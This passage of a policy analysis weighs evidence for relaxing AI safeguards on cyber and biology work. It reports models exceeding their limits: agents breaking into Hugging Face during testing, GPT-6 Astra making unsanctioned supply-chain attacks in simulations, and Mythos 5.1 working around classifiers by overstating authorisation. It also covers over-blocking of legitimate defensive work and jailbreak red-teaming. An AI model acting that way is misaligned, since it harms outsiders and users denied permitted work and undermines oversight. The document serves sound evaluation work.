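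Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Nobody was watching the network or responding to incidents. A router misconfiguration let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked any patches released since September. The network was small and had no cloud services, which Thesis9 notes could make an attack easier or harder, since a small network also offers fewer ways in.

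AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, because a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve on it. But it is closer to a ceiling for what OpenAI's safeguards hold back in this setting, because an attacker who spends the same effort and also has to get past the safeguards should not do better.

Deciding whether to relax restrictions requires comparing results at two levels of access, which this test doesn't do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged. At these prices, it would be cheap to run the same range with the default safeguards, then with the looser ones that vetted defenders get. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, but because all twelve attacks were on one network,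 they are weak evidence of how many real companies would be breached.

The result is also weak evidence of defensive benefit, because each run ended when the model had the hash, and a company is safer only if somebody then closes the route the model used. At $168, an attack on a company's own network would still be a very cheap penetration test.

How long attackers go without these capabilities depends on open-weight models. In AISI's 2025 tests, these lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and AISI has since found narrower gaps. It warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the older lag held for GPT-6 Astra, attackers and defenders could both download a comparable model by about mid-2027, and both ΔB and ΔH would shrink.

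### Exploit-writing benchmarks and the first "Critical" rating

Cyber ranges test a whole attack on one network, whereas exploit benchmarks test one step of an attack on many pieces of software. The largest exploit benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is built from 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without authorisation. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret string that it could not otherwise reach, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

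With the models' safeguards off and standard software defences disabled, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. Turning the software defences back on reduced success substantially but not to zero. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed attempts.

ExploitGym also offers a rough measure of marginal uplift, because Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, on the same tasks, and it succeeded on four. So in May 2026 the argument that attackers could download an equivalent model was weak, at least for this skill. The comparison is imperfect because a skilled attacker has other tools, but it is the right kind of comparison, and developers could repeat it for every relaxation.

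Benchmarks of this kind quickly become too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an older test of writing exploits for known flaws. A perfect score leaves no room to measure further improvement, and the model may have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 severe V8 flaws first made public between June and August 2026. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so these results, unlike AISI's, describe a configuration that the company intended to give vetted defenders.

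These results formed part of the case for OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can take a general goal and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. Its most direct evidence came from tests led by security experts. Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It built another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system full control.

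The results of an outside test were less dramatic. Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, the success rate was 39% for Astra and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

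The disagreement is partly about wording, because the threshold doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and "hardened" can describe anything from an up-to-date browser to a bank with security analysts working overnight. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the Critical rating under the second condition, but nobody was defending that network. Evasion is presumably the most important skill once defenders are watching, and Astra scored 52% on the evasion tasks among Irregular's smaller tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor. So there is strong evidence that these models can break well-built systems, but little that they can beat an alert security team.

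The rating led OpenAI to restrict access. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features at first, and that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate defensive work. The Critical threshold marks the point at which a capability is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but none of these benchmarks has a set score above which defenders would gain enough to justify loosening those safeguards.

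Testing with safeguards off can do damage. OpenAI's agents, while running ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoys, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This kind of shortcut can also corrupt a score, which is why Wang and colleagues have every success checked.

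### Trials with human participants

A model that succeeds alone may still be of little use to a person who doesn't know what to ask or who has to do the work by hand. The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial run by the research organisation Active Site, the same trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

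The trial included five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

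Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. From it, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

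This result does not prove that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Based on the counts, AI could plausibly have lowered the completion rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. This counts against a very large effect, such as the one in Righetti's model, where a future AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates. It does not exclude a rise of three or four points, which would matter enormously for harms on the scale of an epidemic.

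The design is still useful for decisions about relaxation because the models ran without safety classifiers. The AI group therefore had something close to relaxed access, while the comparison group had no AI. A third group with the normal safeguards would probably have performed somewhere between these two. If so, the gap between the two groups is an upper limit on what relaxing the safeguards could add for similar participants. A larger trial that found almost no gap would therefore be good evidence that relaxing them was safe with respect to novices.

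The trial would have to be recent, though. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived in the seventh week and Opus 4.1 in the last. The same companies have since released GPT-6 Astra, the Mythos family and Gemini 4, which no participant used. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

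Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice.

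The two results most likely differ because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also frequently gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, though newer models may well have overcome this weakness. If hands-on skill is the real barrier, relaxing biology safeguards adds less risk than the computer tests suggest, but only until models get better at teaching that skill or laboratories automate it.

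Computer security has no such barrier, because the work happens on a screen, yet randomised trials are scarcer there. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes one with 40 participants, matched in pairs by penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no AI. Security experts graded the severity of the 128 flaws in the study's findings, which is better than only counting them because one critical flaw can matter more than dozens of trivial ones. Working alone, the agent never gained a foothold on an internal machine.

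This design can isolate the effect of AI help on a human tester, which AISI's ranges do not measure. But the researchers chose a widely accessible setup that is far weaker at this work than the models developers now restrict. The trial is therefore better evidence about the tools attackers and defenders already have, which are the baseline for marginal uplift, than about what relaxing restrictions would add.

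### Controlled tests of defence

The biggest controlled test of automated defence was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

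Because the contest scored repairs as well as discoveries, it came closer to measuring defensive benefit than any of the attack tests did. The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, so on this software they could usually fix a flaw once they had found it. Outside a contest, however, the delays come later, while patches wait for maintainers to accept them and users to install them. The final also did not compare systems built on restricted models with systems built on less restricted ones, so it can't show what relaxing restrictions would contribute. Its results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

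Tests of people defending systems with AI help are rarer still. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), each participant tries to repair four programs based on real projects, two by hand and two with an AI assistant, with 30 minutes for each. Nobody tells them what the flaw is or where to find it. Because each participant works both with and without AI, differences in skill between participants affect the comparison less, so even a small study can detect smaller effects.

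Patching is also the defensive task that safeguards obstruct least, so a study of it could show a large benefit from AI and still provide almost no evidence about the benefit of relaxing safeguards. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to test work that the default safeguards block, such as malware analysis.

Other defensive evidence has no comparison group. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise improved a real system, but it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the staff would have found in the same time without the models, or with more restricted ones.

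There is more evidence about attack than defence partly because attacks are easier to test. An attack has a clear end point, such as a stolen hash, that a computer can check. A good defence is harder to check because it must keep the system working as before and resist attacks that may never come. Developers' safety frameworks also require them to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but developers face no similar consequence for skipping a trial of defensive benefit. They are relaxing restrictions to help defenders, but most of the evidence they rely on is about attackers.

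### A trial of relaxed access

A direct test would take organisations that have passed a developer's vetting and randomly give half of them relaxed access. The other half would keep the standard safeguards for six months and then get the same access. Both groups would use the same underlying model with the same budget, so that any difference came from the safeguards. The researchers should assign whole organisations rather than individuals, because colleagues share tools and findings. Participants in both groups should be free to use other products, since ΔB includes only what the relaxed model adds to the alternatives.

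The main outcome would be the number of serious flaws that each organisation fixed in the systems it runs, as judged by assessors who don't know which group it is in. Counting fixes prevents the trial from looking successful if organisations find many flaws but leave them unpatched. At the end, the researchers could also commission the same authorised attack on every participant's network and compare how far it gets. Zero Energy suggests that an AI model could soon carry out such attacks at a modest price.

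Suppose organisations with standard access fix an average of 20 serious flaws in six months, with a standard deviation of 20 (both numbers are invented). The trial would need about 250 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% improvement, or about 60 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 50% improvement. The smaller trial looks feasible for a large developer, and a benefit too small for it to detect would be a weak reason to accept much extra risk.

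Some defenders would reasonably object that the trial withholds protection from half of them, especially during a wave of attacks. But developers already make some defenders wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Choosing the first group by lottery would have added almost no burden, although that group would have had only a few weeks to fix anything before other customers got the model.

The trial would probably underestimate the benefit in one respect. If an organisation with relaxed access repairs a flaw in open-source software, the organisations in the other group receive the repair too. The researchers could record such repairs separately.

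Even a well-run trial would measure ΔB far better than ΔH. If 250 organisations each used one relaxed account for six months, the trial would cover 125 account-years. If serious misuse occurred at the break-even rate from the earlier example, one per 1,000 account-years, there would still be an 88% chance that none would occur during the trial.

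## Testing the safeguards that remain

A trial with a few hundred accounts would probably include no serious misuse, so a developer that wants to estimate ΔH has to supply the harmful requests itself. It sends them, or pays others to send them, to a model with the safeguards that will remain after the relaxation, and counts how many get through.

### From labelled requests to government testers

The simplest test uses a labelled set of requests, which people or an AI system have already sorted into harmful and harmless. The developer runs the classifier on the set and reports its catch rate, the share of harmful requests that it blocks. A high catch rate is stronger evidence when the set contains more harmful requests. If the classifier blocks all n of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A classifier that blocks all 300 harmful requests in a set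 could therefore still miss one in 100. To rule out a miss rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 harmful requests, and the classifier must block all of them.

The labels can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes how the company measured false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic sampled real traffic from two older models and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. Real traffic is better than invented requests because it includes the odd ways working defenders phrase things. But the grader and the classifier are both AI systems applying Anthropic's policy, so the measurement misses any error they share. Security professionals could check for shared errors with little effort by relabelling a random sample.

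Single requests are a poor model of an attack that takes hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a more realistic test that uses whole tasks. Anthropic ran its cyber safeguards on 410 attempts to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and they flagged 407, a miss rate of 0.7%. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, in attempts that could last 300, so the model had often done some of the work by then. The miss rate doesn't show whether that work would be useful to an attacker.

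Test cases like these don't capture how attackers react to being blocked. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of getting at least one through. With a 3% miss rate, the chance is 78%. Real attempts are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but a small drop in the catch rate can matter a great deal against a persistent attacker.

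Developers therefore also test with attackers who adapt. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, the attacker is an AI model without safety training, which can call the safeguarded model up to 400 times and is told when the safeguards block it. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic can repeat the test on each new model, which makes it useful for before-and-after comparisons. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. However, the test covers only attacks that the attacking model can devise.

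Human experts can be more inventive. Trajectory Labs, one of three outside testers whose results appear in the September card, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws with Fable 5.1. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable provided almost no uplift in those sessions. The company could check this by giving the same testers only the weaker model.

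The other two testers also found little. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions and got useful information on two of 100 dual-use ones. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 100 attempts still allows a true success rate of up to 3%. Anthropic contracted at least the first two of these firms, which gives them some reason to please their client, although their professional reputations give them a reason not to.

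A bug bounty pays outsiders only for the weaknesses they report, and it attracts people the developer would never have thought to hire. According to Contrast Security, a software security company, Anthropic reported that bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 before its launch and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. If the institute got further in much less time, the testers' skill probably matters more than their hours, and a developer that reports only hours gives little evidence of how rigorous the testing was.

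A pass-or-fail result also captures this kind of partial progress poorly. Anthropic now grades jailbreaks by severity, and in September it had no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe grade for Fable 5.1.

### Two changes to Fable's classifiers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost every biology question blocked, because it had prioritized coverage over precision to release the model sooner. Blocked requests went to a less capable Opus model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then created new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Fable 5 can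 now answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

Since the September change in cybersecurity safeguards, every user has been able to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to write exploits. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. According to Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the blog of a company that sells controls for AI agents, the change reduced interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

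| | Biology, August 2026 | Cybersecurity, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in blocks | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
| Published evidence on harmful requests | No figures in the announcement | Catch rate on a labelled set; results from an automated attacker and three outside testers |
| Asserted without a figure in the text | The classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research | "Significantly" fewer blocks on defensive coding |
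| Rate of missed harmful requests | None in the announcement | Close to zero on the labelled set, whose size the text does not give |

A fall in blocked requests is almost no evidence of how many harmful requests get through. In a hypothetical example, a classifier blocks 1,000,000 harmless requests a month before retuning and 150,000 afterwards. It also receives 200 harmful requests a month, and its catch rate for these falls from 99% to 97%, so the number it misses rises from 2 to 6. The developer can truthfully report 85% fewer blocks, although three times as many harmful requests now get through. It could report the same figure if the classifier had stopped catching harmful requests altogether, because 200 blocks in a million are too few to change the rounded percentage.

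The retuning in this example might still be a good decision. Each additional miss comes with 212,500 fewer harmless blocks. If a harmless block costs the user $1 in lost time, the change is worthwhile as long as the average miss does less than $212,500 of damage. Many misses in cybersecurity probably do less than that, for example when someone gets an exploit that is already public. In biology, if a miss has a one in 100 million chance of leading to an engineered epidemic, its expected cost is about $210,000, based on the earlier estimate of $21 trillion per epidemic. So the same retuning could be clearly worthwhile in cybersecurity and only about break even in biology, and a developer can't tell which applies without knowing the number of misses.

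To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 99% to 97%, the developer would need about 770 harmful requests for each version of the classifier, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same requests. A company that can sample millions of conversations could easily run a test of this size. Anthropic did test the new biology classifier on harmful content, so it presumably has a similar figure, and publishing it would strengthen the case more than the 85% figure does.

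The cyber change has much better support, with one reservation about the catch rate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the labelled set of harmful requests, meaning they catch essentially everything in it. The set therefore can't show whether one version is slightly worse than another. A harder set, on which the old classifier missed a few per cent, would better show the effect of a relaxation.

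A deeper problem is that these tests cover only what Anthropic still wants to block. Anthropic now permits looking for flaws in source code, so when an outside tester got Fable 5.1 to identify one, the company correctly recorded no failure. Its reason is that defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the binary. That holds for a bank's private software but not for open-source software, where anyone can read the code and a single flaw may affect many organisations.

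Anthropic also concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, the model that takes over after a block, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its capability tests. This can't be quite right for the work Anthropic has just permitted, because Fable 5.1 now handles those requests itself. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, produced at least a memory crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June card. The 17-point gap roughly indicates how much capability the relaxation added for everyone, including attackers. The relaxation may well be worth it, but ΔH should include this added capability.

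The layers underneath the classifiers can change at the same time. Anthropic also sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas without the classifiers or the standing instructions it adds on its own website. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. It also did worse than the recent Opus 5, mainly because of its responses to questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations under the same conditions, Fable 5.1's underlying model did worse on biological weapons than Mythos 5. Anthropic says the website's instructions and the production safeguards reduced these gaps.

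The effect of weakening a model's refusals depends on whether the model and its other safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 3% of harmful requests and the model would answer 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.15% of harmful requests get past both. If the model would answer every request the classifier misses, 3% get past both, 20 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how much their failures overlap, so a developer that relaxes one should rerun the harmful requests on the complete system.

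### The cost of blocking too much

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. These statements can both be true. If one session in 50 is security work and the safeguards interrupt all of those sessions and no others, they interrupt only 2% of all sessions, but defenders cannot use the model for security work. The false-positive rate for a relaxation meant to help defenders should therefore be calculated as a share of defenders' sessions.

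The complaints about biology were similar. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* says users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task, and it quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. These anecdotes come from users in general and don't show how much research anyone lost. Professional biologists had grounds for a more serious complaint, because Fable 5 was still unusable for their research after the August rewrite.

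The benefit of removing a block depends on what the user got instead. Opus 5 can probably explain a cholesterol result about as well as Fable 5, so the user loses little when that question falls back to Opus 5. The difference is larger in advanced work, where Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks. But the August change mostly unblocked everyday and clinical questions and left the advanced work blocked. An 85% fall in fallbacks may therefore restore much less than 85% of the benefit lost to over-blocking, and very little of what it restores reaches people who build defences against epidemics.

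The controlled evidence on security work measures refusals but not their consequences. *Defensive Refusal Bias* measured refusal rates on test prompts, with no real networks at risk. A more useful study would follow defenders after a block and record whether they reworded the request, switched to another tool or left the job undone. Only leaving the job undone is a clear loss of protection, although an hour's delay during a break-in could do as much harm.

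It also helps to know whether the classifiers or the model itself blocks requests. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 without its classifiers refused no harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and 0.34% of them when given the website's instructions. If this extends to security and biology questions, nearly all of Fable's over-blocking comes from the classifiers, which Anthropic rewrote for biology in several weeks. On OpenAI's advanced security requests, however, the model itself did nearly all the refusing. In that case, a developer has to train a different model to help defenders and then repeat the capability and safeguard tests on it.

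### Testing identity checks

For vetted users, identity checks provide much of the protection that classifiers provide for the public, by establishing who applicants are and what work they do. A developer can test these checks much as it would test a classifier, by having testers apply under false identities and counting the approvals. If it rejects all of 100 such applications, the true approval rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule. The false-positive rate is the share of honest applicants the developer turns away, and small security teams without certificates will be affected most.

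None of this helps when a thief takes over an approved account. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys, a key stolen at a random moment would keep working for up to three and a half days on average if nobody noticed. That limit is useful against a slow attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in well under a day, so a thief with a similarly capable model would have time for several such attempts. With a customer's consent, a developer could use one of the customer's keys from an unfamiliar machine and time how long anyone takes to close the account. This would also test the developer's live monitoring.

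Dishonest employees are harder to test for, because they are who they claim to be. Anthropic expects Red Team Access organisations to do background checks, but these depend on the employer's judgement and mainly find people who have been caught before. A volunteer at a customer firm could act as a dishonest employee by making requests that nobody at the firm has authorised. This would show whether the employer or the developer notices, but not how many real employees would make such requests.

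Honest users can also go beyond what they have permission to do. A penetration tester hired to attack a bank's website might also break into its payment supplier's systems, out of carelessness or curiosity. The model usually has no evidence of permission beyond what the user has typed. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised, which puts honest testers at a disadvantage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so lying is more likely to work. A developer could instead ask users to prove that they control a system, for example by placing a code on the server, as website certificate issuers already require. Evaluators could then measure how often the model agrees to attack a system without such proof.

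### Whether the model stays in scope

A model that works for hours without supervision can leave the agreed scope even if its user didn't intend it to. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Cyber as better aligned and better at staying within bounds. Both matter more for such a model than for an ordinary assistant, because vetted users get it with fewer filters and use it on real systems.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model of the same generation, suggest that such results depend heavily on the scenario. When OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in with decoys, Astra never targeted the surrounding infrastructure. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from September, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks,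 which reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on. The institute had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk.

The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. The classifiers would be on for the public but not for vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue, so the result is probably more relevant to those defenders' access than to everyone else's. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most informative figure would be the rate of out-of-scope actions per task, measured across many different scenarios with exactly the safeguards that Daybreak Red customers have.

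Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with a few cases in which it launched helper agents without permission checks, these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was pursuing the user's task. At a rate of one in 10,000, an agent that produces thousands of completions during a penetration test could produce such a case within a few jobs, though the same rate would be excellent for a chatbot.

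Keeping a model within its authorised scope mainly protects outsiders from careless users and from models that go beyond their instructions. A dishonest user can falsely name somebody else's hospital as the system to test, and a model that simply follows the stated scope will attack it. Tests of this safeguard should therefore include false authorisations and count refusal as the correct result.

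## Measuring defensive benefit in real use

Safeguard tests help a developer estimate ΔH, the added harm. The largest body of field evidence on ΔB, the added benefit, comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that uses Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, so Glasswing lifted a complete block on access for a small group of defenders.

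### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April, with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. In October, Anthropic moved existing members to the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification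 Program.

Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose who goes first, but the benefit per account is probably highest in Glasswing as a result. A good result at Microsoft is weak evidence about the benefit of giving Defense Access to a three-person consultancy.

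Within about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

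Outsiders cannot check most of this, because partners keep their flaws private until users have had time to install patches. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to examine.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

The most detailed early figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May. By then, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had collected 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical and the other 16,817 as less serious.

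Six independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidate flaws. Staff time limited how many they could check, because a reviewer has to reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity. They found that 1,587 were real and 165 were false alarms. Of the real flaws, 1,094 were at least high in severity, and the other 493 were less serious than the model had estimated.

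Anthropic projected from these proportions that its existing scans would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection depends on the 4,450 unchecked findings resembling the checked ones. If reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the real total is lower.

Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of the affected projects. Some of these were not among the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports of all severities, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. It had yet to report a further 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Writing a useful report takes time, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

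Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allows before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Finally, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and Glasswing was adding to the load.

Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only patched flaws. If so, it leaves out the slowest cases and understates how long patching takes.

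### What had changed by November

Later figures provide a test of the first of Anthropic's reasons. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave May totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, across all severities. As of 2 November, the same public dashboard listed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%.

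By November, the 90-day window had closed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Unannounced fixes and duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its totals could raise that percentage, but the early date of the May report clearly explained only part of the shortfall.

Between the two counts, Anthropic each day added about 91 suspected flaws, reported 21 and learned of three patches. In June, Garrity (2026) had estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that reporting the original 23,019 would take about 2.4 years at the early pace. Reporting continued at close to that pace while the backlog grew by more than half. This is the risk identified in the queueing models, that faster discovery mostly lengthens the queue.

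In response, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans the code of projects that sign up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers check the findings themselves. This removes the queue for Anthropic's reviewers but moves their work to volunteers, who were already scarcer.

### VulnCheck's count of 217

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who has followed Glasswing since it began, considers its results underwhelming. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports his count from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which in early November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds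 that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while Anthropic's total of suspected flaws rose by nearly 12,000.

The ledger's count of 217 fixes is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard's 629 patches, which include fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421 patches. Over the next two months, the dashboard gained 208 patches while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

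The denominator matters as much. VulnCheck divides 217 by all 37,966 suspected flaws and gets about 0.6%, but nobody had reviewed most of those flaws. As a share of flaws that had been reported to maintainers, the figure is 4% by the ledger and 12% by the dashboard. Both are low, but a standard that required "evidence of fixes" would have to specify which count to use.

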